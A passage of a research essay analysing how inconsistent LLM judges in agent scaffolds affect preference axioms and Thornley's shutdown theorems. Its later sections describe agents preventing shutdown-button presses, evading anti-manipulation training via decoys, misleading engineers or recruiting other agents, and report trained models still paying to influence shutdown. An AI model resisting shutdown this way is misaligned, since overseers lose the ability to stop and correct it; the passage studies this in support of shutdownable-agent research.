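Gottweis and colleagues' Co-Scientist gives each new hypothesis an Elo rating of 1200. It compares highly ranked hypotheses in simulated debates with several turns, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn. It prioritizes matches between similar hypotheses and matches that involve new or highly ranked ones. It then writes more hypotheses by combining or improving the top-ranked ones, and these also enter the tournament. A verdict can therefore affect which ideas the system develops next, as well as how it ranks the existing ones.

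The researchers tested the effect of presentation order in 2,000 matches. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the second hypothesis when given a simple comparison prompt, but a debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. They base this on the score differences between the two orders, which were spread symmetrically around zero. That rules out a strong overall preference for one position, but they don't report how many verdicts changed when the order was reversed, or whether any of those changes affected which hypothesis led. Position bias in the single-turn comparisons could also affect which hypotheses rank high enough to be debated.

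Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations and cite a study of how intransitivity affects it, but they don't report a count of cycles in their tournament. Matching similar hypotheses may make cycles more likely, since cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were most common among closely matched chatbots.

The ratings do contain information about quality. On GPQA questions, Co-Scientist's higher-rated answers were correct more often, and its highest-rated answers were correct 78.4% of the time. This doesn't show how much the tournament helped, because the system also revises its answers. In a separate analysis of 134 questions, the best revised answers were correct 75.4% of the time and the best unrevised ones 70.9%, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

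On 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's best Elo ratings rose as it spent more time on a goal. These ratings come from the system's own judge, so they could rise because the hypotheses improved or because later hypotheses suited the judge's biases. Independent support comes from a smaller test on 11 research problems, in which human experts preferred Co-Scientist's hypotheses to those of the other AI systems.

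An expert reviews the top hypotheses before anyone tests them in a laboratory. In a study of leukemia drugs, this review took about three hours. A bad tournament verdict could still keep a good idea from reaching the expert, but it couldn't lead to an experiment without the expert's review.

### Completed runs on a computer

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by clicking, typing and running code. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) have such an agent attempt the same task several times from identical starting states. Their scaffold, Behavior Judge, summarizes what changed on the screen during each run. A judge then reads all the summaries in one prompt and picks the best run.

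Behavior Judge was tested on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. With ten runs by GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded on 60.2% of tasks, compared with 49.8% for a single run and 50.4% when a judge scored each run separately. With GPT-5, it raised success from 62.6% to 69.9%. Part of the gain came from having the judge compare summaries of the runs. When it compared screenshots instead, GPT-5 Mini's success rate was 56.0%.

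On 159 tasks where some of GPT-5's runs succeeded and others failed, the judge picked a successful run 78.4% of the time. The researchers reviewed the judge's apparent errors by hand and raised the figure to 92.8%, because OSWorld's scoring scripts reject some valid solutions. They describe reviewing only those apparent errors, so the correction could only raise the score.

Four of the 12 remaining errors involved the handoff between writing code and clicking. In some, the agent's clicks overwrote correct work its code had done. These failed runs had detailed summaries, and the judge chose them over successful runs in which code did everything in one step. This resembles the preference for unnecessary tool calls that Wang and colleagues called effort bias.

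Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues chose a single prompt over a tournament because it was faster and cheaper. Like Bhandari and colleagues' list of actions, the single prompt avoids cycles but can still violate option-set independence. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't report whether reordering the summaries changed the choice. Testing this would have been cheap, since judging ten runs cost about $0.03 per task, compared with $0.72 for each run.

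*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a tournament to choose among completed runs. A judge evaluates each pair of runs repeatedly on three criteria, and the scaffold submits the run with the highest score. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses this system as a baseline and quotes an 88.0% success rate for the system when choosing among five runs of each of 89 terminal tasks.

These scaffolds choose after the agent has acted, so the judge can look at results instead of predicting them. Each run needs its own copy of the environment. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that runs can interfere with one another if they share an email account or a shopping cart. If an engineer rehearsed three database moves on copies of the server, the judge would have more evidence than if it read only three written plans.

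### Actions chosen during a task

A few agents select actions as they work. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) describes a computer-use agent that builds a tree of possible action sequences. At each branch, a judge scores the alternative actions together, because its scores would be less consistent if it rated each action separately. The agent reached about 77% on OSWorld, but this figure reflects the whole system, including its tree search and its use of lessons from failed branches.

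Tang and colleagues show the judge each action and its result, so the judge is again comparing actions the agent has already tried. An action's score can depend on which alternatives appear beside it. Their mathematical analysis of the search allows for this dependence but doesn't establish how often it changes the agent's choice.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a coding agent that evaluates candidate actions with a rubric and drops the weak ones early, so it doesn't need many complete runs. Bhandari and colleagues' agent also selects an action at every turn, but not by tournament. Guan and Du's best-move task is closer to a tournament over actions because each candidate is a move that nobody has played yet, though a chess position is much simpler than a company's servers.

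Without a judge, an agent can choose the action it proposes most often. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested this on two sets of web tasks. On WebArena-Lite, ten proposals per step raised success from 38.8% to 43.2%, and twenty gave no further gain. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with twenty, probably because the agent proposed the same action in different words, which split its votes. A pairwise judge could recognize two wordings as equivalent, but a comparison with majority voting would need to use actions like these and record the judge's verdicts with each pair shown in both orders.

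## Whether a verdict that flips shows a missing preference

When a judge changes its verdict after the order of two plans is swapped, evaluators usually record a tie, and a scaffold like Guan and Du's picks one at random. Both responses treat the judge as having no preference between the plans. If it really has no preference, and slightly improving one plan wouldn't give it one, its preferences are incomplete. But a judge that assigns each plan a single utility can produce the same verdicts, so a swap test alone can't distinguish the two cases.

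### Preference as reliable choice

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X when offered the two. It lacks a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. Thornley uses this definition as shorthand for the behavior that matters when people want to shut an agent down, and doesn't claim that it captures everything the ordinary word means.

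A judge that picks plan B in 70 calls out of 100 has no preference by this definition, although it would count as preferring B under a majority rule. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a noisy judge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, either option in any pair has some chance of winning, so the judge would have no preferences, even between a careful plan and one that deletes the database. One fix is to count a choice as reliable if the judge makes it at least 95% of the time. The judge then prefers one plan to another when the first is ahead by at least ln 19, or about 2.9, on the log-odds scale.

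The scaffold also affects whether the agent's choice varies. Suppose a judge at temperature zero always picks the plan it reads first. If the scaffold randomizes the order, the agent chooses stochastically and lacks a preference. If the scaffold always puts the older draft first, the agent always chooses the older draft and so prefers it. Some theorists say instead that an agent without a preference keeps the status quo. Thornley objects that some sets of options have no obvious status quo, though in a sequential challenge the incumbent plan is a natural candidate.

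### The sweetening test

An agent may choose stochastically because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. To find out which, a tester starts with two options, X and Y, between which the agent has no preference. The tester improves Y just enough that the agent prefers the new version, Y+, to Y, and then offers the agent a choice between Y+ and X.

An agent that is indifferent between X and Y, and prefers Y+ to Y, has to choose Y+ over X, because transitivity puts Y+ above X. If the agent still chooses stochastically between Y+ and X, its lack of preference between X and Y wasn't indifference. No utility function that represents a lack of preference as equal utility can describe such an agent, because u(X) = u(Y), u(X) = u(Y+) and u(Y+) > u(Y) can't all be true.

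In Thornley's ice cream example, someone may choose stochastically between pistachio and mint, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. But if the shop added raisins to the mint, Thornley would choose the pistachio every time. Thornley calls such preferences locally incomplete, and wants shutdownable agents to have globally incomplete ones, where no improvement to an option would end the lack of preference.

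In the database example, the developer would first check that the judge reliably prefers the slightly shorter Saturday closure to the original, then compare the shorter closure with the regional move.

### Verdicts that hold under every presentation

Economists faced a similar problem with people whose choices depend on a default option or the order of a list. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe each choice by a set of options A and a frame f, which is information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order of two plans in a prompt is a frame, but a plan's length is not, because it is part of the plan. Their ranking places x above y only if the chooser picks x over y in every frame. They identify conditions under which such a ranking explains all the choices and is transitive, though possibly incomplete. Under stricter conditions,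 it is also complete.

In one of their examples, the options x, y and z have values of 1, 2 and 3, and the chooser adds 1.5 to whichever is the default. The chooser keeps the default when comparing x with y or y with z, but picks z over x whichever is the default. The resulting ranking puts z above x and leaves y unranked against both. A judge with position bias that adds 1.5 to the plan it reads first gives the same results.

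Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use a related rule. Under it, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the other options are. One application they mention is people whose choices reverse when the options appear in a different order. This relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose an agent's judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and its scaffold varies which plan gets a bye to the final. Each plan wins when it gets the bye, so none is unambiguously chosen over another, and the rule leaves all three unranked.

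The rule needs care when verdicts are random. If a judge picks the better plan in 88% of calls, it will pick that plan in both of two calls 77% of the time, but in all of ten calls only 28% of the time. With enough calls, a noisy judge would be counted as having no preferences at all. A developer should therefore compare the judge's usual verdict with the plans in one order to its usual verdict with the order reversed.

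An unranked pair doesn't prove that the chooser has no preference. Bernheim and Rangel wanted a guide to people's welfare that never overrules their choices, and they deliberately avoided claims about underlying objectives. Salant and Rubinstein warn that a ranking derived this way mixes preferences with the procedure for choosing. In one of their examples, a chooser orders options by preference and also by attention, and considers only the first few in the attention ordering. The derived ranking places a above b only if a is higher in both orderings, so attention counts exactly as much as preference.

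### A threshold that looks like a gap

In the additive model, a judge at temperature zero picks the same plan in both orders only if the utility gap exceeds the position term. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule of this form in 1956. As *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains, Luce's chooser prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

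where δ is the smallest difference the chooser can notice. A ranking of this kind is called a semiorder. For the judge, δ is the size of the position term.

Suppose the judge adds 1 to whichever option comes first, and the utilities are 0 for Y, 0.6 for X and 1.2 for Y+.

| Pair | Utility gap | Verdict with the better option first | Verdict with the better option last |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.6 | X | Y |
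| Y+ and X | 0.6 | Y+ | X |
| Y+ and Y | 1.2 | Y+ | Y+ |

The judge reliably prefers Y+ to Y, but when it compares X with either one, its verdict flips with the order of the options. By the sweetening test it has a preferential gap, even though all its verdicts come from one utility function and a position term. Its answer probabilities still contain the full ranking of Y+, then X, then Y. Averaged over both orders, they are 62% for X over Y and 62% for Y+ over X. A developer could also recover the ranking by fitting a position term, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends.

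Random noise can produce the same appearance of a gap. A Bradley-Terry judge with no position bias might have utilities of 0 for Y, 1.8 for X and 3.6 for Y+. It would pick Y+ over Y 97% of the time, but would pick X over Y, and Y+ over X, only 86% of the time. If a preference requires picking the same option at least 95% of the time, this judge counts as preferring Y+ to Y but as lacking a preference between X and either of them.

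The axiom the judge violates depends on what "no preference" means. If it means that the options are tied, then Y ties with X and X ties with Y+, but Y+ ranks above Y, so the preferences are complete but not transitive. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) calls this pattern weak intransitivity. If "no preference" means that the options are unranked, the preferences are incomplete, but the strict rankings are transitive because two gaps larger than δ add up to a gap larger than δ.

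Bernheim and Rangel define two weak relations. Under the first, x ranks at least as high as y if the person ever chooses x when y is available. This relation is always complete, but for the judge in the table it violates transitivity. Under the second, x ranks at least as high as y if, whenever the person would choose y with x available, they would also choose x. For the same judge, this relation is incomplete. Thornley's definitions also suggest that the judge's preferences are incomplete, since Thornley's condition of behavioral transitivity applies only to deterministic choices.

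Testing a larger improvement can distinguish a semiorder from some gaps in preference. Suppose the judge reliably prefers Y+ to Y, and reliably prefers a further improvement, Y++, to Y+. In a semiorder with utility u and threshold δ, u(Y++) must exceed u(Y) by more than 2δ. X can't be within δ of both Y and Y++, so the judge must rank X against at least one of them. If the judge ranks X against neither, no single utility with one threshold fits the verdicts. However, the position term might be larger when two plans are very different than when they are two versions of the same plan, and then a single utility could still fit.

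### Improving one option in steps

For a fuller test, the developer writes seven versions of one plan, each slightly better than the last, and compares each version with a fixed alternative X many times in both orders. The first two judges in the table have a utility function that places the versions from 3 below X to 3 above it, in steps of 1. The third has a preference gap that none of these improvements closes. Each figure is the share of verdicts that favor the version over X, averaged over both orders.

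| Version | Noisy judge | Temperature zero, position term 1.5 | Judge with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 95% | 100% | 50% |

The noisy judge's share rises at every step, while the share for the judge with a gap stays constant, though it could be 30% or 70% instead of 50%. The position-biased judge is harder to classify because its share is flat in the middle and jumps at the ends, a pattern that a local gap might also produce. Examining the two orders separately doesn't always help, since a judge with a real gap may also choose by position when it has to answer.

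The probabilities behind the verdicts are more informative. If the judge has one utility function and a constant position term, its log-odds for the version over X rise by the same amount at each step in either order, even while the verdict stays the same. If the judge has a gap, the log-odds don't change. If the provider reveals these probabilities, the developer can read them directly, as Wasson and colleagues did. With a judge that reasons before it answers, the developer would have to sample the reasoning many times, because a single piece of reasoning can push the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

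The versions also need to be compared with one another, to distinguish a gap from random choice. Chawla and colleagues model hard choices partly as coin tosses. A judge that tosses a coin on 30% of its calls would never pick any option more than 85% of the time, which would flatten the curve against X and the comparisons between versions by the same factor. A gap would affect only the comparisons with X.

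### Seven grades of happiness against an alligator

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a similar experiment on outcomes instead of plans. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying one property. After people revised the versions and GPT-5.5 checked them, they kept 100 ladders, each made up of an original outcome and its six variants. Each of 16 model configurations compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order, mostly at temperature zero.

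When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared versions with the fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of the curves never fell as the version improved. That share ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

*Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from MINT, the researchers' laboratory, describes GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between ten minutes of a person's happiness and saving one alligator from death. The model chose the happiness less often when the description changed from mild to ordinary happiness, and also when it changed from happiness matching the best moment of the person's life to happiness exceeding it.

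A falling curve fits neither a noisy maximizer nor a constant gap. It shows a cycle only if the share falls from above one half to below it, because the model then prefers the better version to the worse one, the worse one to the alternative, and the alternative to the better one. Ajayi and colleagues interpret any falling curve as a cycle, so a fall from 90% to 80% fails their test even though the model still prefers both versions to the alternative. The 40% failure rate therefore overstates how often the models' preferences were cyclic.

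Chance could also cause some falls. If the 20 calls for each version were independent, a model whose true share rose from 50% to 60% would appear to fall about one time in five. Repeated calls at temperature zero are usually much more alike than independent calls would be, so chance probably explains less here. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been unable to distinguish some neighboring versions.

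More reasoning reduced the failures in all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The share of curves that never fell rose from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the largest. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the share dropped from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence about gaps, because a completely flat curve passes its main test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, but its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning, only 58% of its curves had a statistically significant trend, compared with 77.2% for the average configuration, although it ordered the versions correctly 98.2% of the time. This pattern could come from a gap, or from a strong preference if saving an animal's life outweighs ten minutes of happiness however intense. Ajayi and colleagues report that the models' shares were generally near 0 or 1, not one half, which favors strong preferences. Counting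 the flat curves with shares near one half, separately for each order, would test for gaps more directly.

### Small differences in quality

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers of graded quality. They wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, and answers that met anywhere from none to all five. The judges could declare ties.

The small model Llama-3.1-8B compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. On 58 pairs, it picked the same position in both orders. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, it picked the better answer 61% of the time, and when one met five more, 100% of the time. A position term would produce this pattern. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, picked the better answer 94% of the time when the difference was one requirement. A stricter prompt made it more cautious and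 lowered that to 50%, and the verdicts it no longer got right became ties.

Usami and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter prompt raised the judge's threshold for naming a winner or made it worse at detecting differences. The experiment is also small. Its answers differ along a single scale, but a sweetening test also needs an option with a different mix of strengths, like the pistachio in Thornley's example.

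### What declared ties reveal

Letting a judge decline to choose seems a simpler way to find gaps, but the results vary widely. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences and asked them to compare bundles of items. In one experiment, the two models almost never answered "can't decide" when that was correct because the stated preferences didn't settle the comparison. They correctly answered all the matched comparisons that the preferences did settle. By contrast, when *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their own preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

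A judge sometimes declares a tie when it has a preference it could have reported. Usami and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B make 204 comparisons in which one answer was known to be better. With a neutral prompt, it was right 168 times, wrong 35 times and declared one tie. With a strict prompt, it declared 67 ties and gave 48 fewer correct verdicts but only 19 fewer wrong ones.

Ties can also come from a coarse scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied a judge that scored answers separately and used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. In a matched test, asking for a direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%, and effective accuracy in choosing between two answers rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

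### Counting a flip as a tie

When an evaluator records flipped verdicts as ties, which axiom appears to fail depends on how the evaluator interprets a tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) says transitivity is violated when x ties with y and y ties with z but x doesn't tie with z. If flips count as ties, the judge with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 violates transitivity by this measure. An evaluator who treated the same ties as missing preferences would say that the judge violates completeness.

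How an agent's scaffold handles a flip can affect which plan the agent carries out. Suppose the scaffold starts with Y+, challenges it with X, then challenges the winner with Y, and tosses a coin whenever the verdict flips. X replaces Y+ half the time, and when it does, Y replaces X half the time. The agent therefore carries out Y in a quarter of runs, even though the judge would pick Y+ over Y whichever plan comes first.

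By Thornley's definition, this agent's preferences are incomplete, whatever the cause inside the judge. When offered two options at a time, it always chooses Y+ over Y and chooses stochastically between X and either of them. The preferential gap is limited, because the agent would always choose an improved version of Y over X if its utility were above 1.6. If the scaffold instead averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders and chose the more probable option, the agent would have a complete ranking with the same judge, with Y+ first, X second and Y last.

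## What the inconsistencies change in the shutdown theorems

An agent that picks plans through an inconsistent judge can violate completeness, transitivity or option-set independence. Thornley's three shutdown theorems assume these conditions in different combinations, so some of the theorems may not apply to such an agent. That alone doesn't make the agent safe to switch off, because the theorems imply nothing about agents that violate their conditions.

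### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Suppose the engineer in the database example has a button that stops the agent. The First Theorem covers a moment at which the agent can do one of three things. It can leave the button alone, in which case it expects someone to press the button with probability g. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. Its choice affects nothing else. Let P be the lottery the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U the lottery it expects if nobody does. The theorem has six conditions:

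1. Option-set independence.
2. Transitivity.
3. Backward induction. The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses the prediction to work out what each present action leads to.
4. Indifference to attempted button manipulation. The agent is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
5. Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other inside a larger lottery.
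6. Better chances. The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X, with Y otherwise.

An agent that meets all six conditions reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers U to P, and to cause one if it prefers P to U. By backward induction, the agent treats leaving the button alone as the lottery gP + (1 − g)U, and preventing a press as fP + (1 − f)U. Because f is smaller than g, preventing a press gives a higher chance of U, so an agent that prefers U to P prefers preventing a press to leaving the button alone. It reliably acts on this preference because Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another available one.

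An agent with no preference between U and P would escape this result, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack a preference. The theorem assumes option-set independence, transitivity and completeness. If an agent meets these conditions and has no preference between lotteries X and Y, it prefers any improved version of either lottery to the other, and it prefers either lottery to any worsened version of the other.

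The proof starts from completeness, which rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. Let X+ be any lottery it strictly prefers to X. It weakly prefers X+ to X, and X to Y, so by transitivity it weakly prefers X+ to Y. If it also weakly preferred Y to X+, transitivity would make it weakly prefer X to X+, which contradicts its strict preference for X+. It therefore strictly prefers X+ to Y. The same argument covers the other cases. Option-set independence lets us state a preference between two lotteries without listing the other options.

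Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent whose job is to discover facts. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. The agent's trajectory can be short or long, and it can discover zero to five facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. If it lacked a preference between one short trajectory and two long ones, it would be indifferent between the two long ones, which contradicts its preference for the one with more facts. So for each short trajectory, there is at most one long trajectory where the agent lacks a preference between the two. It therefore lacks a preference on at most six of the 36 pairs, and on the other 30 or more it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

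The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up for that influence. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, as any reasonably patient agent would. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down after the first step and shutting down after a second step in which it discovers nothing. By transitivity, it would rather find nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than find 50 facts and then shut down. It would therefore give up 50 facts to keep running. More patient agents would give up more, so what they lose by interfering with the button won't reliably deter them.

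### Conditions a tournament scaffold can fail

For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, no condition got a clear "yes" to both. An agent that fails backward induction doesn't think even one step ahead, for example, and an agent that fails better chances can hardly act sensibly under uncertainty.

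Tournament scaffolds can violate transitivity without any special training, but Thornley doubts that intransitivity would keep an agent shutdownable. A cyclic judge supports that doubt. Suppose the judge picks preventing a press of the shutdown button over leaving the button alone, leaving it alone over causing a press, and causing a press over preventing one. In a knockout among these three actions, whichever gets the bye wins. If the scaffold assigns the bye at random, the agent interferes with the button in two runs out of three. The developer could always give the bye to the plan that leaves the button alone, but a scaffold that can recognize that plan could choose it without a tournament.

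A cycle may also have nothing to do with the button. Transitivity is a condition on all of an agent's preferences, so one cycle among three ways to copy a database violates it. The same judge might still always choose preventing a press over leaving the button alone, and the agent would then behave as the First Theorem predicts.

Violations of option-set independence are more promising if a designer chooses them carefully. Thornley discusses Stuart Armstrong's 2015 proposal to add a correcting term to an agent's utility function. The term varies so that the agent is always indifferent to whether someone presses the shutdown button. Thornley sees some promise in this but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents still fail to be shutdownable. A round robin with a cyclic judge violates the condition by accident, because removing one plan can reverse the order of two others.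 If only one of those two plans disables the button, whether the agent disables it depends on whether the model happened to write a third plan.

A noisy maximizer can satisfy all the listed conditions and violate only the assumption that agents never take an action they disprefer. Suppose a Bradley-Terry judge favors preventing a press over leaving the button alone by 1 on the log-odds scale. It picks preventing 73% of the time in a single call, and a majority of 11 calls picks it about 95% of the time. The extra calls that make the agent better at its job therefore also bring its behavior closer to the theorem's prediction.

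Rare interference can also add up. If an agent has a 5% chance, independently on each occasion, of trying to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, it has about a 40% chance of trying at least once in ten occasions.

Developers could also try to train an agent to dislike manipulating the button, which would violate the fourth condition. Thornley considers this a natural idea but sees no way to confirm that the aversion is general and strong enough. An agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy, mislead the engineer or ask another agent to block it.

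*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the fourth condition is less plausible once someone has asked the agent to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it. The request is also evidence that carrying on could end badly, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. In a tournament scaffold, the engineer's request could go into the judge's prompt and change the verdict. But Thorstad's argument depends on the agent caring about human preferences or about the harm that people are trying to prevent, and Thornley wants a safeguard for agents whose training has failed to produce such concerns.

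### The Second Theorem with a threshold

Noise and position bias can both leave an agent without a reliable preference between options whose utilities differ by less than some threshold δ. The Second Theorem doesn't cover such an agent, but a similar result covers one that follows Luce's threshold rule, preferring X to Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y) + δ.

Suppose it has no preference between X and Y. Their utilities then differ by at most δ, so u(X) is at least u(Y) − δ. Let X+ be better than X by more than 2δ. Then

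u(X+) > u(X) + 2δ ≥ u(Y) + δ,

and the agent prefers X+ to Y. The same reasoning covers improvements to Y and losses to either option. So the Second Theorem's conclusion returns for any change larger than twice the threshold. No smaller bound will do, because X may start a full δ below Y and have to finish more than δ above it. If δ is zero, every improvement counts, as in the original theorem.

The threshold for a reliable choice depends on the scaffold as well as the judge. If a choice counts as reliable when the judge makes it at least 95% of the time, taking the majority vote of 11 calls lowers a Bradley-Terry judge's threshold from about 2.9 to about 1 on the log-odds scale, and using 101 calls lowers it to about 0.3. More calls don't shrink a position term at temperature zero, but averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders removes it.

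In the fact-finding example, suppose a trajectory's utility is the number of facts in it, whatever its length. There are 36 pairs of different length and 30 pairs of the same length, 15 among the short trajectories and 15 among the long ones. The table shows how many pairs the agent has no preference between.

| Threshold | Different-length pairs without a preference, out of 36 | Same-length pairs without a preference, out of 30 |
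|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | 36 | 30 |

With a threshold of 1, the agent loses ten preferences about when it shuts down and ten about how many facts it discovers. The two losses are equal at every threshold, so noise makes the agent worse at its task as fast as it makes the agent neutral about shutdown. By the time the agent has no preference about shutdown, it can't reliably choose five facts over none.

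The example also makes the noisy agent look better than it should by valuing short and long trajectories equally. An agent that keeps running usually has time to discover more, so a realistic choice might be between shutting down with two facts and carrying on to find five, a difference well above a threshold of 1.

What matters at the button is the difference between preventing a press and leaving the button alone. If the agent maximizes expected utility apart from its threshold, that difference is

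(g − f) × [u(U) − u(P)].

Suppose preventing lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. If continued operation is worth two more facts, preventing gains 0.8 facts in expectation, which is below a threshold of 1. The agent then has a preference between U and P but none between the two actions, which violates better chances. If continued operation is worth three more facts, the expected gain is 1.2 and the agent reliably prevents a press. With 50 facts at stake, cutting the chance of a press by three percentage points is enough. A threshold therefore protects the button least when the agent has the most to gain from keeping itself running.

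Even below the threshold, the agent doesn't reliably leave the shutdown button alone. It picks a plan at random or picks whichever one the scaffold lists in the position its judge favors.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. In the fact-finding example, such an agent would keep all 30 preferences about the task and have no preference in the 36 pairs whose trajectories differ in length. A threshold can't produce this pattern, because a large enough improvement to a long trajectory always crosses the threshold.

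Thornley argues that these agents would not resist shutdown at random, even though they choose at random between different lengths, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between lengths that are guaranteed. It gives every possible length some probability whatever it does, and its actions only change those probabilities. The following example compares two actions for an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

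| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 90% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 10% | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because it expects to get more paperclips that way. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length. Resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether it shuts down early or late, so it reliably allows shutdown. Thornley derives this behavior, called Neutrality, from the lack of preference between lengths and one further condition. An agent with no preference among several lotteries won't give anything up to make some of them more likely than others, just as someone who doesn't mind which ice cream a wheel selects won't bribe the shop to bias it.

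The argument requires that resisting shutdown hinder the agent's goal at least a little. Thornley expects that it almost always will, because time and energy used to resist can't also go toward the goal. But an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It might also take its success in resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips if it survives.

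A noisy judge would weaken this safeguard. The agent allows shutdown because it detects that resisting would lose it one paperclip. If its judge had a threshold of one paperclip or more, the agent would have no reliable preference for allowing shutdown. Random verdicts and position bias therefore can't replace the preferential gaps Thornley wants, and they can prevent those gaps from keeping the agent willing to be shut down.

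Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested a way to train such agents. Their reward function, called DReST, pays less when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe its earlier choices, so it does best by varying the length at random. They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button changes how long the episode lasts. The researchers scored each agent on two measures. With L for the length of the episode and C for the number of coins,

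Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / E*(C | L = l),

where E* is the most coins any policy could expect to collect in an episode of that length. Neutrality is highest when all lengths are equally likely. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given how long the episode lasts. The agents learned to score well on both.

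*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. On new grids, neural-network agents trained with DReST were 11% or 18% more useful, depending on the training algorithm, than agents trained with a more conventional reward. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave them a new kind of problem in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

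| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest option, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

After this training, an agent that always took its most probable option would almost never give something up to influence shutdown, but one that chose at random according to these probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time. Neutrality requires that an agent never do so. The models are small, and the experiment didn't put them in a scaffold with a judge.

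Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not count the coins an agent forgoes by not lengthening an episode. Suppose an agent can press a button that extends an episode from two steps to five, giving it time to collect more coins. A conventional agent presses it. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it forgoes, yet both can earn the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

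Thornley anticipates a similar objection and replies that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers staying out of jail, whereas the agent has no such preference for a longer trajectory. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but the agent still loses the coins. Thornley adds that neutral agents can still make long-term investments. They can accept less money at the first step for more at the second, because that trade doesn't require making a longer trajectory more likely.

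### Whether the inconsistencies would last

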